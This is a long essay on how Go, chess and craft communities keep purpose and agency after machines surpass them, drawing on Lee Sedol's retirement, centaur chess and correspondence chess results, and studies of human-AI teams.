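# How human communities keep purpose and agency after machines surpass them

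## When machines overtook human players and makers

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a computer program built by the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul. Plaat (2026) notes in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, that experts had thought such a result was at least ten years away. Lee (2024) recalled in *8 years later* that he had expected a casual experiment and an easy win. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), says in *From games to biology and beyond* that more than 200 million people watched.

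Go has few rules. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board and removing any opposing stones they completely enclose. A player has to work out local fights move by move and also judge, largely by feel, what a loose group of stones in one corner will be worth a hundred moves later. Chess requires the same two abilities, but with more exact calculation of captures and threats. Both games take years to learn well. China, Korea and Japan have dedicated Go schools, and their best professionals are stars who live on their prize money.

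Since 2016, Go has been a surpassed activity, one in which the best machine reliably outperforms the best person at the central task. People still play it, teach it and pay to watch it. Other communities reached the same position earlier, some long before computers existed.

### From the power loom to AlphaGo

Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in England in 1785, and improved versions filled British cotton mills in the 1820s and 1830s. One mill worker could tend several looms at once. Hand weavers could not match the price, and their trade shrank over the following decades. In December 1969, the Japanese company Seiko began selling the first quartz wristwatch. A quartz watch keeps time by the vibrations of a small crystal and drifts by seconds a month, compared with seconds a day for a good mechanical watch. Within a few years, cheap quartz watches kept better time than the finest hand-finished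 ones.

It is easier to date when machines overtook people in board games, because there is a champion to beat, although the first case, checkers, is not clear-cut. Chinook, a checkers program from the University of Alberta, lost a title match in 1992 to Marion Tinsley, who had lost only a handful of games in forty years. In their 1994 rematch, they drew six games before Tinsley withdrew because of illness and the title passed to Chinook. The program thus became champion without ever winning a match against the best human player. In 2007 Chinook's developers, led by Jonathan Schaeffer, proved by computation that checkers is a draw when neither side makes a mistake, so no one can do better than draw against a program that holds the solution.

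In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in New York. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own, the best human players stayed ahead of machines into the 2010s. In 2013 the program Ponanza beat an active professional in a public game without a handicap, and in 2017 it beat Amahiko Sato, who then held the Meijin title, by two games to none. By then the Go program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, and later in 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie.

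### The gap in 2026

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated D points above an opponent should take 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the game points, so a lead of 400 means about ten game points for every one the opponent takes. Magnus Carlsen heads the human list for December 2026 with 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Volunteers who play engines against one another keep separate lists. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rated the free engine Stockfish 18 at 3829 in one variant of chess and 4093 in another.

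The engines on those lists play only other engines, so their ratings may not be comparable with Carlsen's. Stockfish's own two ratings differ by 264 points, which suggests that a rating depends heavily on the pool of players it comes from. If the ratings were comparable, a gap of 1,025 points would mean that Carlsen would score roughly one point in 370 games.

Games with a head start are better evidence because people actually play them. The volunteers who build the chess engine Leela Chess Zero run programs on the website Lichess that start with pieces missing. One plays without its queen, the strongest piece on the board, while its human opponent gives up only a knight. It scored over 86% in its first 300 games, against opponents including several international masters and a grandmaster, according to Leela Chess Zero's *leela odds challenges on lichess queen for knight double knight odds*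 (2026). The games allowed about three minutes a side, and the organiser responded to the results by giving the human players an extra second per move. The same people would presumably do better with an hour.

A smaller handicap for the engine leaves people very little room for error. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), nobody who started a rook ahead of the engine won with an accuracy below 97%, and some lost with 90 to 92%. Accuracy is Lichess's score for the quality of a player's moves, based on analysis by another engine, Stockfish.

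In Go, the weaker player's head start is extra stones on the board. Kim reports in *Can't stop AI in Go* that Lee said in March 2026 that, since retiring, he had lost to engines even with two stones, and had later barely won a game in which he had unlimited time and the program had a 20-second limit. Shin Jin-seo, the current world number one, has done better. According to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), he beat the engine KataGo 2–1, but he also had two stones and much more time than the engine.

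### How engines learn

An engine is a program that plays a board game or judges its positions. Plaat describes the classic design as two functions, search and evaluation. The search runs through possible sequences of moves and replies, and the evaluation gives a number to each position where the search stops. The program then chooses its move by a method called minimax, working back through the tree of moves from those numbers and assuming that each side always picks what is best for itself.

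Deep Blue worked in this way, and its evaluation relied heavily on human chess knowledge. Programmers set the value of a rook and the penalty for an exposed king, and grandmasters helped them adjust the figures.

Nobody managed to do the same for Go. The game has about 10^170 possible positions, and strong players could not turn their judgement of them into usable rules. The first advance came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising lines of play instead of trying every move. It made Go programs much stronger, but still no match for champions. In AlphaGo, DeepMind combined it with neural networks, large sets of numbers that are adjusted by training on examples. AlphaGo first trained on games between human experts. Hassabis writes that it then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and training reinforced the strategies that won.

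AlphaGo's successors did without the human games. Self-play training is a loop:

1. The network starts with random numbers, so the first games are nonsense.
2. At each turn the search, guided by the network, looks some way ahead and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
3. When the game ends, the program has a record of the positions, the moves the search preferred and the winner. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves and the result.
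4. The improved network guides the search in the next batch of games.

DeepMind designed AlphaZero and gave it the rules of chess, shogi and Go, but no examples of good play. After only hours of training, it surpassed the best chess engine of its day.

Those hours required thousands of specialised chips, which few organisations could afford. But Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained KataGo on fewer than 30 graphics processors. In 19 days it surpassed the final version of ELF OpenGo, an earlier program that copied AlphaZero's method and had trained on thousands of processors for two weeks. In March 2026, on a stage in Seoul, Lee asked an AI agent in ordinary language to make him a Go program. Kim reports that this took about 20 minutes and that Lee, after a few moves, judged the program stronger than AlphaGo. The event was publicity for a start-up and hardly a test.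 Still, a Go association that wanted to limit its members' access to engines could no longer do so by negotiating with a single company.

Chess engines took longer to stop relying on people to evaluate positions. The Stockfish project deleted the last of its hand-written evaluation code in 2024. According to Stockfish's release notes, its newest version is up to 44 Elo points stronger than the one on Banks's lists and relies on a network trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a Leela network. Human volunteers still write the search and run the training.

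### What a community can lose

People can still play chess when machines play it better, so the effects on people need separate terms. Purpose means community members' reasons for taking part and for trying to do the activity well. Agency is members' power to make their own choices within the activity, and the community's power to set its rules and standards. Felt agency is a person's sense of being in control, which can persist when the machine makes the choices. For example, someone who has memorised fifteen opening moves from an engine may feel in full command of the game while playing them.

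Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over economies, culture and states as AI replaces the human participation they depended on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the more familiar scenario of a sudden takeover. It includes weaving among the narrow tasks that earlier machines took over while people moved on to other work.

Clubs and trades are much smaller than economies, and how far their experience applies depends on what exactly they lost. Five losses are worth keeping apart, because a community can suffer any of them without the others:

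- Participants are the people who take part. Lee wrote that Go became more popular in Korea after his defeat, although he himself retired three years later.
- Livelihood is the income members earn from the activity. Handloom weavers lost theirs while they could still weave as well as ever.
- Skill is what members can do unaided. A town where everyone wears quartz may one day have no one who can mend a mechanical watch.
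- Authority over standards is the power to say what counts as a good move, a good piece of work or a competent practitioner. Lee told an audience in December 2025 that engines play without hesitation the moves that teachers forbid their students, as Asia Business Daily reported.
- Control of its own rules is the community's power to decide how the activity runs. For Shin's match people chose the handicap and the clocks to make the chances roughly equal, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

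Lee says that Go has become more popular, though he gave no figures and was writing on the blog of Google, which owns DeepMind. If he is right, the game gained participants while its teachers lost much of their authority. That loss was already visible during the 2016 match, when professional commentators took AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be exactly where the program needed it. Lee does not regret the change. He thinks that human players had trapped themselves in fixed ideas, and that students now learn far more by studying games played by AI. A gain on one measure may therefore require a loss on another, and whether the result is good depends on what members wanted from the game to begin with.

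The five also differ in how easy they are to check. Membership and incomes are recorded. Skill has to be tested without the machine, and authority shows only in small things, such as whose verdict ends an argument about a move. Purpose can't be measured directly. Participation is a rough substitute, because people may keep turning up out of habit or for the company after they have stopped trying to improve.

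### Who has to decide

In games, federations hold the most direct power. FIDE, the International Chess Federation, writes the laws of chess and keeps the official ratings, and national Go associations award professional ranks. People still certified AlphaGo, which received the highest rank, 9 dan, from China's association. Coaches have no such formal power, but they decide when a pupil may look at the engine's answer, which probably affects skill more than any official rule does.

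Guilds and trade associations decide who counts as trained in a craft or profession and what may carry the maker's mark. Sponsors decide whether a contest between people is still worth paying for. Lawmakers matter when a community's own rules don't cover the people who threaten it. A chess federation can bind everyone who enters its tournaments, but mill owners didn't have to join any organization the handloom weavers ran, so only Parliament could have set terms for both.

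## Testing whether people still improve on the machine

A community that a machine has surpassed can still work with it. In chess, a person and a program working together are called a centaur, and the more general term is a human-machine team. Working together improves results only while the person adds something the machine lacks. In chess, that period began in the 1990s, and estimates of when it ended range from 2015 to 2023. People who run other activities need a way to test whether human input still improves the machine's results.

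### Three scores to compare

The test needs three scores on the same tasks: the person alone (P), the machine alone (M) and the team (T). The person improves on the machine if T is higher than M. T being higher than P shows only that the machine helps the person, since a chess beginner could beat their own score by copying every engine move.

One might expect that T could never fall below M, since the person can always accept the machine's answer. In practice people overrule it, and some of the time they are wrong. Suppose a person overrules the machine in a fraction r of cases and is right in a share q of them, gaining g each time they are right and losing l each time they are wrong. Then:

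T − M = r × (q × g − (1 − q) × l)

If overruling the machine correctly gains as much as overruling it wrongly loses, a person has to be right more than half the time they overrule it to improve the results. Someone who is right 40% of the time does more harm the more often they step in. An organiser can estimate this share, q, by logging every overruled answer and checking later who was right. The machine should have the same hardware and time when it works alone as it has in the team, or the test will measure the difference in resources.

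### Advanced Chess and the freestyle tournaments

In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in the first match of what he called Advanced Chess. Each man had a computer beside him. According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, Kasparov used the program Fritz 5, Topalov used ChessBase 7.0, and both could consult databases of a million games. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) described the aim as "a synthesis of the best of man and machine".

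Kasparov and Topalov drew their six-game match with computer assistance 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers, so the computers seem to have cancelled much of his advantage. But neither player faced an engine playing alone, so the match could not show whether a player with an engine was better than the engine by itself.

The freestyle tournament held online in June 2005 came closer, because it allowed any mixture of people and computers. All four semi-finalists were human-machine teams, and they had knocked out every opponent that relied mainly on a computer. Three of the four included grandmasters. The fourth, ZackS, was a pair of American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they won the final 2.5–1.5 against a grandmaster and his strong colleague.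 Cramton was rated 1685 and Stephen just under 1400, about a thousand points below some of their opponents.

The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They ran several engines on three ordinary computers and picked candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from experience or from what the engines agreed on. Each man then investigated different lines, and they compared the promising ones across engines. They knew how each program tended to misjudge certain positions. They also looked for consequences too many moves ahead for the engines to find, a weakness programmers call the horizon effect. In the decisive game of the final, almost every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first at move 23. The pair played a queen move instead, because it forced their opponent to misplace his queen before he could advance in the centre.

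Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good working method could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse method. Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes the passage. The tournament is only weak evidence for this, because ZackS won one game of the final and drew three, and the pair admitted they had nearly lost an earlier match. Still, the results across the whole field are decent evidence that T was higher than M in 2005.

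### Correspondence chess after the engines improved

Correspondence chess players have days or weeks for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. Its world championship is therefore a contest between human-machine teams, and it has continued through every generation of engine.

A game by Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world final, shows what a person used to contribute. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes a position for which a published opening book gave only one move, castling. Engines of the time rated it highly because it kept White a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that the resulting endgame was a draw because Black could block the dark squares. He offered a trade of rooks instead, reached a different endgame and won.

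Edwards's game against Sergey Osipov in the world final began in 2020 and went less well. He planned to force a black pawn down the board, one square at a time, by manoeuvring behind a locked pawn structure. He needed 37 moves to get the pawn to the square he wanted. The next step would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and a player can claim a draw after fifty such moves. He tried something else and drew. Edwards thinks such long manoeuvres may be the main hope people have left.

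Champions now win far fewer games. The figures below come from Edwards for the 5th final and from the crosstables in ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final* for the other two, which have fuller records.

| World final | Years | Champion's wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | 12 |
| 24th | 2009–2011 | 6 |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 3 |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 2 |
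| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 1, because an opponent died |

In the 32nd final, 119 of 136 games were draws, or 87.5%, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a Chess.com forum post. One player lost 13 of the other 17 games, and without his games the draw rate was almost 97% (116 of 120). Edwards won the title with two wins, and he says one of them came from a clerical error.

Nobody won a game on the board in the 33rd final. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, counted 126 draws and ten wins, and all ten wins resulted from the sudden death of the former champion Aleksandr Dronov. The ten players credited with those wins share the title. The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players, who had finished 54% of their games, roughly 57, by August 2026. Tani (2026), in a report of the same title, reports that all of those games were draws.

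The people may still be contributing even though nearly all the games are draws. If chess is a draw with good play, as most experts believe, two nearly perfect teams will draw even if one has the better human member. There are also far too few games to detect a small advantage. At the 97% draw rate, a person who added one point per hundred games would need about 330 games before the advantage was two standard errors above chance, and a finalist plays only 16.

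Hardware is a third possibility. In American Chess Magazine's *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), Edwards blames the Russian team's poor result at the correspondence Olympiad on sanctions that kept its players from getting powerful computers. He partly credits the same shortage for his win over the Russian champion in the Spanish Masters. However, his own paper dates what appears to be the same game to 2017 and attributes the win to a new move he had prepared before play began. Weaker computers may deprive a team of chances to win, but three of the ten players who share the 33rd title are Russian, so their computers were evidently good enough to draw.

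A better experiment would pit unattended engines against human-engine teams with identical hardware, starting from positions that favour one side. According to The Spectator Australia, engine championships already use unbalanced openings to avoid endless draws. The ICCF has begun its own trial, and one entrant expected 99% of the games to have a winner, according to the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws*, opened by Uski (2025). If each side played both colours, a person's contribution would be easier to detect.

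People still enter the competition, evidently not only to win. The preliminary round grew from 180 players in 2025 to 221 in 2026, although Tani could not find 17 qualified players willing to play in the 34th final.

### When did people stop helping?

Accounts differ on when human players stopped improving on chess engines. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern concluded that the best centaur teams were already mostly drawing against the best engines by the end of 2015, while The Algorithmic Bridge puts the end of useful human input at about 2020. In 2018, a contributor to ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* held that a well-equipped centaur was still the strongest player in the world. He doubted that AlphaZero could easily win even one game against it, but avoiding defeat is much easier than improving on the engine. Edwards, writing in 2023, thought the decisive change had come within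 the previous two years.

Some of this disagreement may be about different tasks. A person with weeks to study one opening could still improve on the engine's moves at a time when a person with an hour for the whole game only weakened its play. The date when people stopped helping also depends on the engine and the hardware.

### Anicker's four phases

In *When machines take over* (2025), the sociologist Fabian Anicker studied 271 hours of commentary on top chess events from 2013 to 2024, along with interviews and forums, and distinguished four phases. These phases can be expressed as comparisons of P, M and T, which people in other fields can use to work out where they stand.

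| Phase | How to recognise it | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Machine hardly useful | T is no higher than P | Before the 1980s |
| Hybridisation | T is higher than P, but P is still higher than M | 1980s to 1997 |
| Asymmetric complementarity | M is higher than P, but T is higher than M | 1997 to the arrival of deep learning |
| AI superiority | T is no higher than M | Since then |

The third phase is the easiest to misread. After 1997 the best machine could beat the best person, but grandmasters still had a feel for long-term plans that programmers had not managed to write down as rules. Engines calculated better and made different mistakes from people. A community that disbanded its human-machine teams as soon as its best player lost to a machine would have given up years of better results.

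Anicker also tracks who has authority over standards. In the third phase, people and machines share it, because a judgement by a grandmaster with an engine carries more weight than the engine's alone. In the fourth, players defer to the engine on which moves are good. This shift is a second sign, but it doesn't measure T independently, because people may defer too early or too late. His evidence that chess has reached the last phase is mainly what players say. One grandmaster told an audience in 2023 that people can no longer correct engines. In 2024, a former title challenger said only that he was not sure a supercomputer would benefit from his help.

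A machine that is better on average can still have a weakness that a person could cover. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games by slowly surrounding its stones in a pattern it failed to recognise. Researchers had found the weakness by training another program to look for it. A human partner who knew the trick could presumably have rescued the program, but would have had nothing to do in most ordinary games. Organisers should therefore test rare and hostile cases as well as typical ones.

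### How far ratings help

Ratings can estimate how M compares with P. Anicker takes the highest rating a person has ever reached, Carlsen's 2882, and the 3642 that Stockfish had on an engine list in April 2025. The gap is 760 points, so the person's expected score per game is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((3642 − 2882)/400)) = 1 / (1 + 10^1.9) ≈ 1/80.4 ≈ 0.012

That is about one point in 80 games. For instance, the person might draw two of the 80 and lose the rest.

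Like the comparison with Carlsen's current rating, this one is only illustrative, because people and engines have separate rating pools. Adding 200 points to every engine's rating would not change the predictions for games between engines, but it would lower Carlsen's expected score against Stockfish to 0.004. Subtracting 200 points would raise it to 0.038. Only a good number of games between people and engines could establish the offset between the two lists, and such games are now rare without a handicap.

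Even an exact figure would leave T unknown. A person who would lose 79 out of 80 games to the engine might still improve its play if they could recognise the few positions where it goes wrong. The ZackS pair did something like this, although their ratings were far below their opponents'.

### Teams outside chess

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in the broadest study of human-AI combinations. It is now mostly of historical interest because the experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, before today's models existed. On average the combinations did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever partner was better alone. Combining the two tended to help where people had been better than the AI, and to lower the result where the AI had been better. Combinations did better on tasks that involved creating something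 than on choosing between options.

Newer experiments in medicine fit this pattern. In 2025 Everett and colleagues tested 70 clinicians on diagnostic cases, some with an AI system designed to compare its opinion with theirs. Clinicians working with the AI scored 82% or 85%, depending on whether they or the AI gave an opinion first, against 75% for clinicians with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%. The difference between the teams and the AI alone was not statistically significant, so the clinicians may have slightly raised or lowered the AI's score. A hospital that reported only the rise from 75% to 85% would not show whether its doctors improved on the machine.

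Bean and colleagues found a much larger gap in a trial of about 1,300 members of the British public, first released in 2025. Language models given a full written description of a medical case named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models about the same cases named one less than 35% of the time, no better than people without them. People using the models did worse than the models alone partly because they left out important details. The models tested alone had a hidden advantage, since somebody had already written out the case for them. In real life, describing the case is part of the task, and an organiser who leaves it out of the test will underestimate what a skilled person adds.

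### Contested goals and thin data

Chess may be a poor guide to other work. Kasparov (2017), in *There's No Shame in Losing to a Machine*, pointed out that business, education and investing lack its strict rules and single goal, and argued that thinking up new directions for AI can never be a machine's job. In the discussion under *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), a reader made a similar objection after Gwern predicted that people would soon become a liability to any team. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had themselves offered chess teams as a model for the wider economy. Gwern's complaint about them is fair, but it doesn't make chess a better guide. The later decline of centaurs proves little about medicine or law if their success in 2005 didn't prove much either.

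When members disagree about what counts as good work, no single scale can measure both T and M. A judge who values comfort in furniture and one who values originality may rank the same chairs in opposite orders. Organisers can still have judges from each camp score the work without knowing who made it. If the team wins with one camp and the machine with the other, more testing will not settle which standard matters more. Somebody has to choose, and members can keep that choice for themselves even if they no longer improve how the work is done.

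People may use this as an excuse. Anicker expects that in fields without clear measures of skill, people will stress the machine's weaknesses and redefine the work so that their own part stays central. One safeguard is to make both sides write down, before the comparison, what result would change their minds. Kasparov offered no evidence for his "never", and his earlier hopes for partnership lasted about two decades in chess.

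The argument that people help where data is scarce is easier to test. AlphaZero could generate as many practice games as it needed, but nobody can do that for a rare disease or a craft with a few dozen surviving pieces. A practitioner may know things that no record contains. To check whether this explains the team's advantage, organisers can write down what the practitioner knows, give it to the machine and run the comparison again. If M catches up with T, the person was supplying information, and the community can still decide who collects it and on what terms. If T stays ahead, the person is probably contributing judgement as well. Either advantage may shrink as the team's own work adds to the records, so organisers have to repeat the test whenever the machine or its data changes substantially.

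## Finding out why members leave or stay

People may want to continue an activity long after they can no longer improve on what the machine does. Correspondence chess players still enter a championship in which nearly every game is a draw, while Lee Sedol gave up Go when he was still far better at it than almost anyone alive. A federation or guild that wants to keep its members has to ask them what they have lost, because a larger prize fund won't help a player who no longer believes the game is an art. It also has to record when they answered, since several of the best-known players later changed their minds.

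### Lee Sedol's retirement

Lee turned professional at 12 and won 18 international titles. According to *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, The Blue Roof's article on his memoir, AlphaGo's earlier games had looked like an amateur's to him. About ten moves into the first game in March 2016, he realised the program had become strong. He lost three games in a row. In the fourth he played a move he would not have tried against a person, hoping the program would miscalculate, and it did. He felt he had cheated, so he played the fifth game straight and lost. His one win, which fans still celebrate, did not give him what he wanted from Go.

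Lee Sedol did not sound like he was about to quit on the day his match against AlphaGo ended. *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee* (Janjevic, 2016) reports him saying that the program was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans". Later versions changed his mind. AlphaGo Master amazed him in 2017. When AlphaGo Zero appeared some months later, he could no longer follow the intent behind its moves, and so could not even be amazed, as he explained in a lecture covered in *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps* (Jo, 2026).

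On 19 November 2019, Lee Sedol, aged 36, sent his resignation to the Korea Baduk Association, which governs professional Go (*baduk* in Korean) in South Korea. Even if he became number one, he told the Yonhap news agency, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019) shows how quickly that explanation spread. He told CNN (2019) that he expected to lose the first game of his farewell match, against the Korean program HanDol, even with a two-stone start. He won that game and lost the other two.

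The headlines mostly left out Lee's other reasons for retiring. He was suing the association over its use of membership fees, and he did not deny that the dispute had influenced his decision, according to The Next Web (2019). The same article says he quit the association in May 2016, which is hard to reconcile with a resignation letter in 2019. He may have left a separate players' body first. He had already announced his retirement once, years before AlphaGo existed, after a dispute over the association's share of international prize money, according to *History of Topics 2009* (2009), a chronicle by Nihon Ki-in, one of Japan's Go associations.

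His results against people also matter. Kazinform's *Go master Lee Se-dol, the only human to beat AI AlphaGo, retires* notes that in March 2019 he had hinted at leaving, after losing to Ke Jie, who was then in his early twenties. Go champions tend to peak young. Power (2019), in *The Power Report*, was not surprised by the retirement, given those hints and an earlier leave of absence.

It is hard to say how much AI contributed to Lee's decision to leave. The 2009 dispute shows that he was willing to walk out over money and governance alone, but he returned within a year that time and has not returned since he left again. AI probably had more to do with his staying away than with when he left.

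### How his account changed

In June 2020 Lee told a television audience that he would not become a professional if he could live his life again. Kim Seul-gi's *Lee Sedol* quotes him as saying that he had learned Go as a scholarly and artistic pursuit, and that AI had made him doubt whether it was really that valuable. In a March 2024 interview, published in The Asia Business Daily as *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, he described the Go of his youth as two people meeting to make a masterpiece, and study with AI as looking at an answer sheet. He said he would happily learn the game again, but might prefer building AI to playing for a living.

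His fullest statement came in a New York Times interview that summer, which Malaysia's The Star reprinted as *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns*. "I could no longer enjoy the game," he said. "So I retired." The article does not mention the fee dispute.

In February 2025 he became a special professor at UNIST, a science and technology university in Ulsan, where he teaches board-game design. His appointment runs to February 2028, according to The Asia Business Daily's *9-dan Lee Sedol appointed as Special Professor at UNIST*. His remarks since then are difficult to combine into one position:

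- In the memoir, he judges the overall effect of AI on Go to be negative. The game now has "a predetermined answer", he writes, and he asks what a professional is for in such a game.
- In April 2026, he called the AlphaGo match an incredible stroke of luck that had shown him how limited his perspective was. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* (2026) covered the event, which Google organised.
- On 31 August 2026, he said he had wanted to show others the way forward in Go and inspire them, and that this became impossible once he had to follow AI. He called himself, laughing, the first person to lose his job to it. He would still accept the match, he told Yeon (2026), in *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생*, and regretted only how little he had prepared.
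- On 9 September 2026, he said that after years of study with AI, players understood it much better and had started to play human Go again. Jang Min-kwon (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화*, reported the talk.
- In October 2026, he said he was still looking for something to replace Go, according to Choi (2026), in *이세돌 '바둑' 대체할 무언가 찾는 중*.

Some of these statements are compatible, since a person can be glad to have played a match and sorry about what followed. The memoir's complaint that Go is now mostly about how closely a player studies AI is harder to reconcile with the September remark, unless Lee had changed his mind or was thinking only of the very best players. The setting may also matter, because Google conducted the March 2024 interview and hosted the April 2026 event, and much of Lee's public work is now talking about AI. An association that had interviewed him only once would have formed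 a clear but misleading picture of his views.

### Thirty professionals

The Korean novelist and former reporter Jang Kang-myoung wanted to know what might happen to writers if programs produced great novels every day. For a book published in 2025, he interviewed 30 current and former Go professionals and six Go experts. *The future came first*, the bookshop Librairie Coréenne's page for the book, has extracts and a long summary.

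Professionals had thought of themselves as the highest authority on Go. After AlphaGo, they had to discard theories they had held all their lives and relearn the game from a program. They kept their jobs but lost some of the respect that came with them. Fans now want commentators to explain the engine's recommendations and have little interest in the commentators' own opinions. A professional who improves quickly may be suspected of cheating with an engine. In the abstract of a Santa Fe Institute talk, *AI: Friend or Foe?*, a former professional who helped organise the AlphaGo match asked why anyone should dedicate their life to studying Go if AI can show the ultimate strategy.

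Other professionals were pleased because engines let them catch up. Some had started Go late, lacked a natural feel for the opening, or had been outside the circles in which top players shared ideas. The same change took away an advantage that others had spent years building. Jang expects people who gain from AI in any field to see its arrival as progress, so a survey's result will depend on how many of them it includes.

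Lee disagrees about who gained. In the lecture that Jo covered, he said he had expected engines to narrow the gap between players, but that lower-ranked players now found it almost impossible to beat the top ones, who understood AI better. Both accounts could be right if engines helped weaker professionals in the opening and the best players everywhere else. Associations can check this from their own records by comparing how often players outside the top 50 beat players in the top ten before and after 2016.

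Jang's most important claim is that other people's use of AI changes the values of those who don't use it. He therefore calls it naive to say, as many do, that AI is only a tool and that anyone who ignores it can keep their own values. In Go, for example, rivals who study with engines might start to win, and spectators and commentators might then judge moves by the engine's evaluation. A player who has worked for years on an original style would then hear that it lowers the chance of winning by three percentage points in the opening, and may come to see it that way too. Jang compares the players' situation to that of taxi drivers, who have to contend with navigation systems, and musicians, who can hardly avoid streaming services.

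The argument is strongest for professionals, whose income and reputation depend on rivals and spectators. It is weaker for friends who play each week and never look up a move. An organiser can test it by asking members who don't use engines what they try to achieve in a game and whether that has changed. Thirty interviews can show that a reaction exists, but not how common it is. Jang also had a position to defend, since he wants governments to control AI much as they control new medicines.

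### People who stayed

Shin Jin-seo was 15 when Lee played AlphaGo. Jang writes that Shin, unlike earlier Korean champions, chose AI rather than people as his teacher. Lee said in September 2026 that he and Shin were as far apart as heaven and earth, and that he would now need handicap stones against Shin. According to Go Magic's *Learning from Pro autobiographies #4*, Shin's four teammates were already out of the 25th Nongshim Cup, a team event between Korea, China and Japan, and he finished it 6–0.

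His reasons for playing are less well documented than his results. The American Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed by Lantz in *go lives*, says that after losing the first game of his July 2026 match with KataGo, he regretted the quality of his play and said he wanted to show the fans something better, or at least reach an endgame. Morse also describes online games in which any professional can play FineArt, a Chinese engine, with a two-stone handicap. The engine wins about 90% of these games, but they are still popular. Many professionals evidently don't mind losing to a program as long as the result doesn't count.

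Older players stayed too. Lee's elder brother, Lee Sang-hoon, told the New York Times in 2024 that professionals were studying the programs to narrow the gap but were still far behind. Lee Chang-ho, the world's leading player in the 1990s, said in May 2026 that seeing an answer is different from understanding the path to it, a view that leaves a player plenty to work on. His remarks appear in The Asia Business Daily's *A Decade After AlphaGo... Lee Sedol and Lee Changho*.

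In shogi, Sota Fujii turned professional at 14 in 2016, shortly before programs beat the reigning Meijin. After winning his first major title in 2020, he said that players had moved from confronting programs to coexisting with them, and that the stories played out on the board had kept their value. The best-known European account from 2016 comes from Fan Hui, the European Go champion, who had lost all five formal games to AlphaGo in private the previous October. He told reporters during Lee's match that one of AlphaGo's moves was beautiful. But Fan was advising DeepMind by then, so his enthusiasm is poor evidence of the mood in European clubs.

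Amateurs may recover sooner. A Korean player who was a philosophy student in 2016 recalls in Go Magic's *Chapter 1* that the first game felt like the end of the world. Ten years later he thinks he overreacted, and he is as keen on Go as ever. He also likes that amateurs no longer have to take a strong player's word for things.

Garry Kasparov is the clearest case of a champion whose first reaction did not last. During his 1997 match against Deep Blue, he became so dispirited that he felt it was over before the last game. The Ringer's *Deep You* quotes his explanation that he was a human being, and afraid when he saw something well beyond his understanding. It adds that other grandmasters kept calling the result a fluke. The next year Kasparov was promoting Advanced Chess. He retired in 2005 while still top of the rating list, saying he had run out of goals in chess and wanted to work in Russian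 politics. By 2017 he was writing that there was no shame in losing to a machine. Anyone who had interviewed him in May 1997 would probably have expected him to give up.

### Telling the losses apart

These people mean several different things when they talk about what AI did to them.

| What was lost | Who reports it | Who is less affected |
|---|---|---|
| Rank: a realistic chance of being the best | Champions who reached the top before engines did: Kasparov in 1997, Lee in 2019 | Players who were never near the top, and champions who grew up with engines |
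| Authorship: finding ideas that others will follow | Lee in 2026 | Members who play mainly for competition or company |
| Mystery: a game without known answers | Lee from 2020, and professionals who had learned Go as an art | Players such as Fan, who enjoyed the new moves |
| Income | Hardly anyone quoted above | Professionals who kept their jobs |
| A teacher's standing | Established professionals and commentators | Amateurs and late starters, who often gain |

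Age and skill are hard to separate. The young players who seem content are also the ones who win, and a 20-year-old professional who loses most of his games might sound more like Lee than like Shin. Some older players stayed, so age alone doesn't determine who leaves.

Lee lost more than rank, because a stronger opponent had once given him something to aim for, as long as he could hope to catch up. He told the 2020 television programme that Lee Chang-ho had been the AlphaGo of his youth, practically a god of Go. In 2001 he led Lee Chang-ho 2–0 in a final, lost the next three games and wept. He beat Lee Chang-ho two years later. A federation could not give players like him that hope by improving its ranking system, but it might be able to with handicap games that people sometimes win.

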